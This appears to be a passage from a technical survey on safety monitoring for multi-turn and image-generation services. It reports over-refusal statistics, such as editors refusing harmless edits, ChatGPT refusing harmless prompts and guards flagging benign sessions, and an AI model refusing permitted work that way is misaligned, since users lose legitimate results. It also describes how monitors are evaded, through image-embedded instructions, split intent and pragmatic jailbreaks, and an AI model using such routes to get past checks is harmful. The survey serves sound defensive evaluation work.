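*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) defines a monitor's false-negative rate as its chance of missing the harmful conversation it handles worst, rather than its average miss rate over a test set. A limit on this rate holds whatever strategy the attacker uses. But a service can't establish the rate by testing alone, because no finite test can cover every possible conversation.

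The two studies don't show whether the judge or the attacker matters more. The most informative experiment would run a reasoning judge against an attacker who adapts to its decisions. Until someone runs that experiment, the monitor's 97.3% recall is best understood as applying to people who don't adjust to it.

### Dialogue that mixes pictures and text

Text and pictures can also become harmful in combination. A user may refer to an object only as "the thing in the second picture", so a check of the text alone can't identify the object, and a check of the image alone can't show what the user wants to do with it. The meaning can change gradually or through a switch of context, a distinction that *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) uses in its test dialogues.

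Huang and colleagues built LLaVAShield for this problem. They had an automated attacker converse with two chatbots in text and pictures, and kept 756 conversations that became unsafe. They added 2,000 harmless dialogues from an existing collection and expanded the training data with altered copies. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to judge whole conversations.

To test whether simpler checks could do the same job, they took 129 dialogues in which both the user and the assistant broke the rules.

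| Guard | What it judges | Harmful users detected |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Pictures only | 14.73% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text only | 15.50% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Single turns with text and pictures | 25.58% |
| All three combined | An alarm from any of them counts | 38.76% |
| LLaVAShield | The whole dialogue | 89.92% |

Even together, the three separate guards caught only 50 of the 129 cases, while LLaVAShield caught 116. This is good evidence that separate checks miss harm that depends on several turns. However, LLaVAShield had an advantage because it had trained on dialogues from the same automated attacker. In a small test without this advantage, it caught 15 of 16 dialogues written by two experts.

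LLaVAShield's false alarms are a bigger concern. It never wrongly flagged a user in its main test, but it flagged 15.1% of users in 1,000 real, harmless conversations. One likely reason is that real conversations are less tidy than the harmless dialogues in its training data. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, flagged 3.8% of these users but missed far more attacks in other tests.

LLaVAShield was built to check chats in which the assistant answers in text, so its error rates don't apply to a service that generates images. Its method of combining numbered images, messages and policies could still be useful there.

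### How false alarms add up

A monitor that makes a decision at every turn has many chances to stop a harmless session. If each decision has an independent false-alarm rate $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $T$ turns is

$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

The table shows the result when $p$ is 1%.

| Turns in the session | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% |

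An illustrator who refines a picture over 50 turns would therefore face a much higher risk of a false alarm than someone who asks for a single birthday card. To keep that risk at 1% over a 20-turn session, the service would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per turn.

The service has to measure how many sessions contain an error, because the per-turn error rate isn't enough to calculate it. Errors within a session are rarely independent, so they tend to cluster in fewer sessions. If 1% of turns have an error, the share of 20-turn sessions with at least one error could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors fall in the same sessions, to 20%, if no session has more than one.

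*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses a suitable measure, the share of safe conversations that the monitor flags at least once. Leng and colleagues' 1.82% is also a rate per session, but their sessions had only two to five turns, and the rate would probably be higher for longer ones.

Errors can cluster in one conversation because a monitor that uses the full history receives the misunderstood turn again with every later request. It may keep blocking the user until they start a new session. Ending the session after one alarm also discards the user's work. For less serious content, the service could refuse only the latest request and let the user continue from the last accepted picture, or it could ask the user to clarify what they want.

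A monitor can also learn to treat conversation length as a sign of harm. In CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 test sessions, every harmful session has three user turns and every harmless one has only one. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that a rule that only counts turns would get a perfect score. On a real service, the same rule would block nearly everyone who revised a picture twice.

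### How Conf-Guard limits missed attacks

The Conf-Guard method sets a monitor's threshold to limit missed attacks over a whole conversation rather than at each turn. It does not limit false alarms. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem developed it for text chat, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

The method needs a score that changes as the conversation develops, with lower values indicating more danger. If the score falls to the threshold or below, the system withholds the latest reply and ends the conversation. The operator chooses the threshold as follows:

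1. Collect $n$ conversations in which someone attacked the system, and mark where each one first became unsafe.
2. Choose $\gamma$, the share of future attacks that the monitor should stop in time.
3. Find the least strict threshold that stops at least $\gamma(n+1)$ of the collected attacks before the user receives unsafe content.

With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, $\gamma(n+1)$ is 54.9, so the threshold must stop at least 55 of them. The extra 1 in the formula represents the next, unknown attack. If that attack comes from the same mixture as the collected ones, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of stopping it in time. The turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, because the method counts whole conversations.

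The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but it is useless if harmless and harmful conversations receive similar scores, because the method can then reach its target only by stopping both. Too few examples cause the same problem. With 15 attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold would have to stop 15.2 attacks, which is impossible, so the method blocks everything.

The researchers improved the score by combining a classifier's output with a measure of how unusual each turn is compared with a collection of harmless turns. They tested this score against an automated attacker and attacks written by people. At a threshold that stopped 5% of harmless conversations, the best version let through 3.4% to 12.5% of the automated attacks. It let through 19.8% of the human attacks on a normally cautious chatbot, and 47.2% when the chatbot's instructions made it more compliant.

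Judging a request before the system answers is harder. With this method, the system responded to at least one malicious prompt in about 60% of the human attacks. This setting is the closest to a monitor that runs before each picture is generated, because in both cases there is no result to examine.

The guarantee also depends on future attacks resembling the collected ones. When the researchers set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the monitor usually but not always met its target. People who attack a live service change their methods when the old ones stop working, so the operator would have to keep collecting new examples.

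The same reasoning can limit false alarms instead. Suppose an operator has 999 harmless sessions and a monitor whose score rises with danger. The operator records the highest score in each session and stops a new session only if its score exceeds the tenth-highest of these. The chance of stopping a new harmless session is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%, provided it comes from the same mix of sessions as the original 999. This limit accounts for session length and for related errors within a session, because each session counts once. However, it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of attacks.

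### What carries over from text chat

Conf-Guard's calculation would work unchanged for image sessions, because it needs only a score and a record of when each session became unsafe. An operator could use a score from a vision-language model and mark the turn that produced the first prohibited picture, or the panel that completed a hateful story.

The thresholds and error rates from text chat don't carry over to image requests. A threshold can fail badly even when it is moved from one set of text conversations to another. Sheta and colleagues chose one using short, polite chats written by a language model, and it wrongly flagged 8.7% of them. It flagged 90.9% of real chats. Some of the real chats contained role-play or text that resembled an attack, which the researchers deliberately kept because real users write such things.

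Image sessions can be hard to follow because a user may ask for 20 versions of the same picture, return to an earlier one or type only "darker". But when all the edits apply to one picture, an image monitor has one advantage over a text monitor, because the latest version shows their combined result.

A service therefore needs examples of its own image sessions, including long and untidy ones. It could first run the monitor without blocking anything and have people review a sample of the sessions the monitor would have stopped. This would show how many harmless users the monitor would interrupt, and at which turn, before any of them lost their work.

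## Checking uploaded pictures, edits and finished images

The meaning of a request to edit a photograph depends largely on the photograph. Suppose a user uploads a picture and writes, "Put him in a jail cell." The service forbids degrading or misleading pictures of real people who have not agreed to them, so whether it should allow the edit depends on who "him" refers to.

| Uploaded picture | What the edit would produce | Verdict |
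|---|---|---|
| A dog next to a chewed shoe | An obvious joke | Allow |
| A cartoon burglar | An ordinary illustration | Allow |
| The user, for a costume-party invitation | A joke about himself | Allow |
| A neighbor, photographed in the street | A realistic picture suggesting that he was arrested | Block |
| A boy of about 14, in a school photo | A picture that classmates could use to mock him | Block |

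A better text classifier would not help, because it would receive the same six words each time. An image classifier that checked only the upload would not help either, because all five pictures are harmless before the edit.

### Judging the picture and the instruction together

A vision-language model that receives both can work through an edit in five steps:

1. Describe the uploaded picture, including any writing or marks on it.
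2. Estimate whether the people in it are real and how old they look.
3. Restate the instruction as a target, an action and a result.
4. Describe the finished picture and how it would differ from the original.
5. Apply the policy to both the change and the finished picture.

In the neighbor example, the target is a man in a street, the action is to replace his surroundings, and the result is a realistic picture of him in jail. The policy forbids that result, although neither the man nor the jail cell would be a problem on its own.

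It is hard to tell from a picture whether a person is real, since generators can produce convincing photographs of people who don't exist. Assuming that any photographic face belongs to a real person is safer. This restricts users little, because most edits, such as brightening a background, are acceptable for real people too.

Age estimates need a margin for error. Suppose a model's estimates are centered on the true age with a standard deviation of four years. To treat at most 2.5% of 17-year-olds as adults, the service must require an estimated age of about 25. Many people in their early twenties would then lose access to adult-only edits, so the margin makes most sense for edits that would seriously harm a child.

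The fourth step matters when the uploaded picture already breaks the rules. An edit can add prohibited content, leave it unchanged or remove it. For example, blurring a wound in a news photo makes the picture safer. A service can allow edits that make a picture safer for most kinds of prohibited content, but not for sexual images of children.

### What image editors respond to

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether image-editing systems take the uploaded picture into account. They paired each of 330 harmless and 330 unsafe pictures, from 11 risk categories, with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral (such as adjusting the brightness), three asked the system to obscure sensitive content, and three asked for something harmful. Because the instructions were identical, any difference in results between the two groups had to come from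 the pictures.

The table shows how often two commercial systems refused, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini.

| Picture | Instruction | Gemini refused | GPT refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Harmless | Obscure content | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Harmless | Harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Unsafe | Obscure content | 20.2% | 20.5% |
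| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% |

Changing a neutral instruction to a harmful one raised the refusal rate by 59 to 76 points. Changing a harmless picture to an unsafe one, while keeping the instruction neutral, raised it by only 14 to 16 points. The systems also refused about a fifth of the requests to obscure content in unsafe pictures, which is a clear mistake if the user is trying to reduce harm.

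The low refusal rate for neutral edits of unsafe pictures is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues count a refusal as the better answer, but they acknowledge that brightening a violent picture may create no new harm. Sharpening a hateful picture could help it spread, however, so whether a model should refuse depends on the policy.

Sexual content was an exception. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to harmless pictures in that category and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed 65.9% of edits to harmless pictures and 68.1% of edits to unsafe ones, so it was no more likely to refuse when the picture was unsafe. Nudity detectors are much older than detectors for hateful imagery, which probably explains the difference.

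Gemini and GPT wrongly refused fewer edits to everyday photographs than to pictures in the main test. On 200 everyday photographs, Gemini refused 3.6% of the neutral and protective edits and GPT refused 0.7%. The paper compares these figures with 14.0% and 11.5% on its main test, but those rates include edits to unsafe pictures. For harmless pictures alone, the main test rates were about 10.9% and 7.0%. Both systems are now more than a generation old, so current rates may differ.

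### Defenses for instructions outside the text

Image editors often carry out prohibited edits when the instruction appears in the uploaded picture or is split between the picture and the message. Researchers have tested several defenses that try to recover the full request before judging it.

Some image editors already use a vision-language model to interpret the picture and the message. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked that model to predict whether the edited picture would be safe, appropriate and legal. The model could reuse its earlier computation, so the check added almost no delay. On 1,054 harmful requests to an open editor with no other safeguards, the check reduced the share that got through from 100% to 66.9%. With the check, the share in individual risk categories ranged from 8.1% to 100%.

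In *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026) had the model state the target, action and result of a request separately before judging them. This "decomposed" check rejected 93.1% of 766 harmful requests, compared with 86.3% when the model restated the request without separating its parts. A text classifier that received words extracted from the picture rejected 78.2% of requests when the picture contained a written instruction, but only 4.1% when the request relied on other visual information.

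The decomposed check achieved its high rejection rate largely by refusing nearly everything. Ye and colleagues also tested 100 harmless requests that combined pictures and text in the same way, under both a strict and a relaxed safety standard.

| Check | Standard | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check from Hou and colleagues | Strict | 68.4% | 56% |
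| Decomposed check | Strict | 93.1% | 89% |
| Self-check from Hou and colleagues | Relaxed | 48.7% | 45% |
| Decomposed check | Relaxed | 66.8% | 40% |

Under the strict standard, the decomposed check was only about 4 percentage points more likely to reject a harmful request than a harmless one. The relaxed standard widened the gap to about 27 points but still refused two out of five harmless requests. None of these versions is ready to block requests automatically, but they could flag requests for a slower check. Ordinary typed instructions might also cause fewer false alarms than the unusual requests in this test.

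### Checking a finished picture with a classifier

The fastest way to check a generated image is to run a classifier with fixed categories, but it cannot detect new kinds of content or account for the user's purpose.

*SafeVision* (2025) compares its guard model, which accepts a written policy, with fixed classifiers, a commercial service and other vision-language models. This table gives some of the results on three sets of unsafe pictures.

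| Guard | Sexual content | Weapons | Violence | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Detector (classifier) | 85.2% | 0.0% | 15.1% | 0.096 |
| Violence-Detection (classifier) | 0.0% | 42.7% | 84.3% | 0.033 |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 88.3% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 0.211 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88.9% | 25.8% | 54.3% | 0.417 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 5.011 |
| SafeVision, label only | 96.9% | 96.8% | 87.7% | 0.065 |
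| SafeVision, with explanation | 95.1% | 98.9% | 88.6% | 0.313 |

Each of the two classifiers does well on its own subject but fails on others, so an operator would need several of them to cover a broad policy. GPT-4o handles all three subjects but takes about five seconds. SafeVision seems to cover a broad range of subjects quickly, though its advantage depends on the test. It beat GPT-4o by 8.6 and 15.5 points on its developers' own collections, but scored 71.4% to GPT-4o's 70.3% on UnsafeBench, which other researchers made.

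*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, October 2026), an independent comparison, found large gaps in widely available tools. It tested three guards at a threshold of 0.5 on a sample of 1,500 pictures from five open generators, mostly made from prompts written to be harmful. Eight people labeled the pictures, with at least four labels for each. Each cell below gives precision, followed by recall.

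| Content | OpenAI's moderation tool | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 98.2% / 30.4% | 64.7% / 70.7% | 10.0% / 20.1% |
| Violence | 93.4% / 68.6% | 93.7% / 63.4% | 59.3% / 37.2% |
| Self-harm | 93.3% / 14.9% | 17.5% / 64.9% | 9.4% / 58.5% |
| Hate speech | 3.5% / 4.3% | 100% / 6.8% | 22.4% / 56.0% |

OpenAI's tool missed 85% of the self-harm pictures, but it usually scored them higher than other pictures (a ranking score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance), so a lower threshold would catch many more. For hate speech, its ranking score was 0.49, so no threshold would help. OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma had no matching hate category in this test, so the researchers used each tool's highest score in any category instead. The poor result shows a gap in what the tools cover, and an operator with a rule against hateful pictures would need another way to detect them.

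The researchers also counted mildly harmful pictures as harmful, so a service with a more permissive policy might accept some of the pictures that the guards missed.

### Checking it with a written policy

A vision-language model can apply a written policy to the finished picture and explain its decision. It can also consider setting and purpose, if the service supplies them. The main drawbacks are delay and the risk that the model misses a small detail or misapplies a rule.

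Breaking the task into parts may reduce these errors. The method in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) rewrites subjective rules more objectively, finds those relevant to the picture and splits them into conditions. The model judges the conditions quickly from the probabilities of its possible answers, and the method also includes slower step-by-step reasoning. *VModA* (2025) instead divides up the picture, checking the written words, the whole picture and enlarged regions, then has a language model combine the answers.

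Reasoning appears to help more with pictures than with text. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares small guards that return only a label with slower ones that reason first. On harmful text prompts, the best label-only guard scored 78.0 and the best reasoning guard 78.7. On pictures, the reasoning guard scored 70.9 against 65.5 on one set and 86.5 against 82.4 on another. A service could save time by using a label-only guard for prompts and a reasoning guard for pictures. It would need to test the guard on pictures first, since one model that accepted images scored only 0.48 out of 100 on the harder set.

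### Checking a caption instead

An operator that already has a good text moderator can have another model caption the picture, then run the moderator on the caption. This is convenient, and a reviewer can read exactly what the moderator received. But the moderator can't recover anything the caption leaves out. For example, "A man sits in a jail cell" accurately describes the edited picture of the neighbor but omits that he is a real person who appeared in the upload.

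Captions may leave out details that matter for safety. Piao and colleagues found that a general-purpose model's captions of unsafe pictures typically omitted the explicit parts, because the model had learned to avoid them. They used a second model to restore the missing details, then trained a guard on the captions. The guard's F1 score was 67.0 with the restored details and 53.2 without them.

Captions also lose fine visual detail. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested chatbots on everyday questions whose danger was visible only in an attached picture. Earlier studies had found that chatbots answered more safely when given a caption instead of the picture. In this test, captions did not help two of the three models and improved the third by only about 4.75%. The test measured safe answering rather than moderation, but a moderator relying on captions would lose the same details.

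Which model writes the captions may matter less than what it is asked to describe. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), text moderators judged posts from their words and neutral captions written by one of three models. Giving one moderator five earlier decisions as examples raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 3.2 points, whichever model had written the captions. The study did not run the same moderators on the original pictures, so it can't show how much accuracy they lost by relying on captions. An operator could reduce the loss by asking the caption model the policy's own questions, such as whether the person looks under 18 and what is written on any sign in the picture.

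### When a harmless picture meets harmless words

A picture of children walking onto a pond covered in thin ice could illustrate a safety leaflet, and a sign that reads "Safe for skating" is fine at an ice rink. A picture that puts the sign next to the children could persuade someone to take a deadly risk.

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, call such pictures "pragmatically" unsafe, after the branch of linguistics that studies how context affects meaning. They wrote 1,400 prompts for pictures of this kind, covering hate, physical harm, fraud and pornography, and ran them on nine generators. Between 7.4% and 69.1% of the pictures were unsafe, depending on the generator. With DALL·E 3, 68.2% of the pictures that its filters allowed were unsafe, so about 52% of all the prompts produced an unsafe picture. These rates are approximate,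 because GPT-4o judged the pictures and it agreed with human labels on only 74.3% of a sample.

Generators that rendered text more accurately tended to be less safe. The safest one got 3.3% of the text fragments right, while DALL·E 3 got 50.4% right. Newer generators spell far more reliably, so this kind of harm has probably become easier to produce.

To test prompt filters, the researchers added 5,600 harmless variants, made by removing or changing either the scene or the words, so a filter that passed every prompt would score 80.0%. The two keyword lists together scored between 79.1% and 79.8%, depending on the category. OpenAI's moderation tool did best on hate, at 80.3%, hardly better than no filter. Latent Guard scored 80.0% after it was retrained on 5,000 examples of the problem.

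Image classifiers did only slightly better. Depending on the category, the Q16 classifier scored 0.3 to 5.1 points higher than the better of two simple rules, passing every picture or blocking every picture.

The online services rejected few of the requests. Liu and colleagues tried 44 of the hate prompts on three services, asking each for two pictures per prompt. Midjourney rejected none of the prompts, Gen-2 rejected 4.5% and Leonardo.AI rejected 11.4%. Of the pictures the services returned, 24.4% of Midjourney's, 36.9% of Gen-2's and 39.7% of Leonardo.AI's were unsafe.

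Later systems do not seem to have solved the problem, although the tests differ somewhat. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) covers harmful combinations of any two harmless things, including separate pictures that a user asks the system to merge. It measures how often a system that can draw both parts avoids the harmful combination. When merging pictures, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 22.76% and Qwen-Image 24.72%. Systems that accept pictures did slightly better than comparable text-only ones but still rarely prevented the harm.

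Some guards, such as the model described in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), are not meant to cover harm that arises from a picture together with the words on it. Reading the words first is not always enough. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that some of the hateful pictures every guard missed had misspelled or distorted lettering that a person could still understand.

A check of the pond picture has to consider the ice and the sign together. If one model classifies the scene as safe, another classifies the words as safe, and a third receives only those two verdicts, the result will be "safe". The third model needs a description of the scene and the text of the sign, or the picture itself.

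### Before or after generation

A service can check a request before generating the picture, check the picture afterward, or do both, as OpenAI does. The two checks use different information and cost different amounts.

| | Before generation | After generation |
|---|---|---|
| What the check can use | The instruction, upload and conversation | The finished picture, plus the earlier material if the service supplies it |
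| What it can miss | Anything the generator adds | The user's purpose and the source of a face |
| Cost of blocking | The check alone | The check and a wasted picture |
| Delay | Can overlap with the start of generation | Comes after generation |

Discarding finished pictures is a fairly small expense when violations are rare. In Yang and colleagues' test, a Gemini edit cost $0.039 and took 6.1 seconds on average. A service that blocked 20 of every 1,000 edits after generation would waste about 78 cents and two minutes of processing. The check itself would delay every edit, by 0.3 seconds at SafeVision's speed with explanations or by five seconds at GPT-4o's, which would nearly double the wait.

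Checking only beforehand has a less visible drawback, which is that it blocks risky prompts that would often have produced acceptable pictures. *SafeEditor* (2025) argues for this reason that safety is best judged from the output. Its model repairs an unsafe picture over several rounds of editing, for instance by making it more abstract, so the user still gets something close to the original request. Repair suits a game scene with too much blood, but it would not help the neighbor, because any version that kept the user's idea would still show him in jail.

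Using both checks catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose the first check has 80% recall, the second has 70%, and each wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, together they catch 94% of harmful requests and wrongly block about 4% of harmless ones. If the second check catches only cases that the first already catches, recall stays at 80%.

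The checks are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence, but the second check still needs the uploaded picture and the instruction. Without them, it receives only a picture of a man in a cell, which could just as well be a still from a film.

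## Testing a moderation method

Before adding a second check or replacing an old one, an operator needs to test it on cases where the right answer is already known. A sound test has five steps:

1. Fix the written policy, including its exceptions, before collecting any cases.
2. Choose the unit that the check will judge, which may be a prompt, a picture, a session or a group of pictures.
3. Collect harmful cases and pair each with a harmless case that closely resembles it.
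4. Have people label the cases under the policy without knowing the check's verdicts.
5. Run the check and report the harm it missed together with the harmless cases it blocked.

The policy comes first because it determines which verdicts count as errors. By default, OVERT, the collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, treats crime in a video game as acceptable. Cheng and colleagues show that small changes to their instructions produce a test for a different policy, such as one that excludes crime in games to protect younger users. Under that policy, a service would be right to refuse a game scene about drug smuggling, but the default test would count the refusal as a mistake.

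Choosing the wrong unit of testing can hide errors. *The Violation State* (2026) compares 10 clean chatbot conversations with 30 "contaminated" ones, which included an earlier problem over real-estate photographs and copyright. The system refused 116 of 120 later image requests in the contaminated conversations, including every request for a picture of a coffee cup, and none of the 40 in the clean ones. A test that sent each request in a new conversation would have missed these errors.

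The unit of analysis also affects the confidence interval. The paper's interval for the refusal rate, 91.7% to 99.1%, treats the 120 requests as independent. But they came from only 30 conversations, and the system refused all four requests in 26 of them, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

### Building matched pairs

If every harmful picture in a test contains blood and no harmless one does, a check that only detects red liquid will get a perfect score. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless pictures remove such shortcuts, but only for the features that both pictures share.

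*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on pictures that are dangerous because of what people can do with them, such as forged records and posters with unsafe medical advice. The test used 500 harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones in the same formats, including guides, notices and app screens. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% of the harmful pictures with a general safety policy and 90.8% when it checked separate conditions for each kind of harm. It flagged no harmless pictures in either case.

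The test may understate how often the method raises false alarms. The harmless pictures had everyday, educational or administrative subjects, so a detector could often have separated them from the harmful ones by topic. GPT Image 2 also made all the harmless pictures, while the harmful ones came from a pool made by several generators. By contrast, in the hateful-story study, Leng and colleagues matched the generator, language and visual style as well as the subject. Even with perfect matching, zero false alarms in 200 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%.

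Tests that attach pictures to requests should also include a control that runs the same requests with a blank picture. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attaching a blank picture raised Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate from 4.5% to 15.6% for harmless text requests and from 76.9% to 92.5% for harmful ones. Without this control, a tester who gave the model relevant pictures and found that it refused more harmful requests might wrongly conclude that it had understood the pictures. The control would show how much of the increase came from the model refusing more requests whenever a picture was attached.

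### MTMCS-Bench and paired conversations

*MTMCS-Bench*, published in January 2026, is a good example of how to pair whole conversations. Each conversation has three user messages and comes in a harmless and a harmful version that differ in only one message. The benchmark tests chatbots that answer questions about pictures, not systems that generate them.

In the escalation pairs, the last message differs. For example, a user with a photo of people near a cliff edge asks what the people are doing and how close they are to the drop. The user then asks either about safety equipment or about which rock might give way. In the context-switch pairs, the first message shows whether the user wants to protect or hurt the people, and the later questions are identical.

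The benchmark uses 752 photos and three altered versions of each. The paper's main text gives 12,032 as the number of dialogues, but the appendix gives it as the number of dialogue turns, which is probably right. For each photo, the researchers wrote a pair of conversations for each of two kinds of risk in each of two formats (with the photo or with a description in words). Each pair contains four different user messages, which gives 752 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 12,032 messages, or 6,016 conversations.

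The evaluation uses four measures. Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, 18,048 in all, test whether a model has recognized the user's intent. A model judge also scores answers from 1 to 5, for safety in the harmful conversations and for helpfulness in the harmless ones, so a chatbot that refuses everything would do badly on helpfulness.

The researchers tested 15 models, all from January 2026 or earlier. The table gives some of the results. "Intent found" is multiple-choice accuracy on the harmful conversations.

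| Model | Escalation: intent found | Safety | Helpfulness | Context switch: intent found | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 74.8% | 3.40 | 3.82 | 94.3% | 4.50 | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 4.32 | 3.45 | 96.0% | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| GPT 4.1 | 62.7% | 2.45 | 3.55 | 87.8% | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.0% | 2.42 | 3.59 | 76.2% | 2.87 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with DPP | 51.6% | 3.74 | 3.57 | 54.0% | 4.05 | 3.84 |

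Fourteen of the 15 models recognized harmful intent more often when the user stated it at the start than when it emerged gradually. The researchers also tried five defenses on Qwen. One of them, DPP, adds protective instructions to the prompt. It made the answers much safer and kept them about as helpful, but Qwen became far worse at identifying what the harmful user wanted in the context-switch conversations, which a single safety score would not have shown.

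A tester could adapt the design to an image service by keeping the pairs and replacing the two 1-to-5 scores. The new measures would be how often the harmful session ends in a prohibited picture and how often the harmless one ends in the picture the user wanted.

### When a model can be the judge

Large tests produce more pictures than people can label, so researchers often use a model as the judge. This is reasonable if the policy is explicit, the judge is not closely related to the system being tested, and people have labeled a random sample of the same cases.

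*MTMCS-Bench* only partly meets these conditions. GPT-5-mini scored the answers and was also one of the 15 models tested. The researchers compared its scores with people's on only 50 answers, and they reported averages. For safety in escalation conversations, the average was 2.77 from the model and 2.81 from people. Averages can match even when the model often scores individual answers wrongly, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

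Zhu and colleagues did a stronger check by comparing the average scores of three model judges with human ratings of 300 pictures, each rated by three people. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.94, and the scores differed by an average of 0.20 to 0.35 points on a five-point scale.

A judge can agree closely with people and still be biased. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a judge's agreement with people was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but the judge favored longer texts. This bias distorted a comparison between two versions of a system because one wrote shorter texts than the other. A judge of pictures could have a similar bias, perhaps toward calling dark scenes violent.

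Judge errors matter most when violations are rare. Let $t$ be the true share of prohibited pictures, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of acceptable pictures that it wrongly flags. The judge will flag a share

$$r = st + f(1-t)$$

Suppose that 2% of pictures are prohibited, and that the judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 6.7% of all pictures, more than three times the true share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for the true share:

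$$t = \frac{r-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05} = 0.02$$

The correction requires $s$ and $f$, which testers must estimate from cases that people have labeled. If people labeled 200 prohibited and 200 acceptable pictures, the method's 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from zero to about 5%, however many other pictures the judge scored. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so in this example it would be better to label more acceptable pictures and fewer prohibited ones.

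A judge may also make more mistakes on one generator's pictures than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises testers not to reuse one set of error rates for several models without justification. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that human labelers' mistakes also carry over into the correction. It helps to have two people label each case independently and a third settle disagreements.

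### Measuring over-refusal

A classifier that detects harmful content can't measure over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that the classifier will label a refusal safe because it contains nothing harmful. Testers have to count refusals separately, which some services make difficult. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) found that Google's Nano Banana had no error code for filtered content, and therefore counted its "unknown" errors as refusals.

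The same request may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested identical pictures and instructions five times. Gemini's decisions were fairly consistent, but GPT sometimes refused a request that it carried out on another attempt. Tests therefore need repeated runs and a fixed rule for retries.

OVERT contains 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, plus 1,785 harmful prompts based on a sample of them. To make most of the harmless prompts, Cheng and colleagues took questions that chatbots tend to refuse and used a language model to turn them into image requests. When people checked a sample, they agreed with at least 92% of the model's "harmless" labels in every category. The researchers then kept only the prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, refused often enough.

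OVERT also shows why testers should name the exact product they tested. DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of the harmless prompts through OpenAI's developer interface and 51.7% in ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT used the same filters with stricter settings.

A low refusal rate on harmless prompts can also be misleading. When the researchers had a model rewrite the harmless prompts about illegal activities, refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%. But only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so many users would have received a picture of something else.

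More recent refusal figures come from tests designed for other purposes. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (September 2026) tests for stereotypes and includes prompts about race, religion and professions. The table compares its results with refusals of the harmful requests in *FVH-Bench*.

| Generator | No image returned, stereotype test | Refused, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 21.2% | 3.0% |
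| GPT Image 2 | 0.3% | 5.4% |

Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 44% of the prompts about race, including some neutral ones that failed on all three attempts. The 21.2% doesn't measure only over-refusal, since a service might reasonably refuse some prompts about stereotypes. But the contrast suggests that the system is cautious about certain subjects rather than about harm in general. GPT Image 2 also makes mistakes. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of tools for interactive stories, it refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

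Tests built from difficult prompts overstate how often a moderation method wrongly blocks ordinary users. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for chatbots, reports that versions of the model flagged 6.1% to 15.4% of harmless queries on two over-refusal tests. On real harmless traffic, they flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of text queries and 0.1% to 0.6% of queries that included other media, such as pictures.

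A good score on one over-refusal test does not guarantee a good score on another. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares text models on XSTest, a widely used fixed set of prompts, and on newly generated prompts. The two rankings had a weak negative correlation (−0.163), so an operator should also test its method on harmless requests from its own users.

### When harmful sessions are rare

The session monitor for hateful stories had 97.3% recall and a 1.82% false-positive rate. Suppose it ran on a million sessions, of which one in 1,000 was harmful.

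| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 973 | 18,182 |
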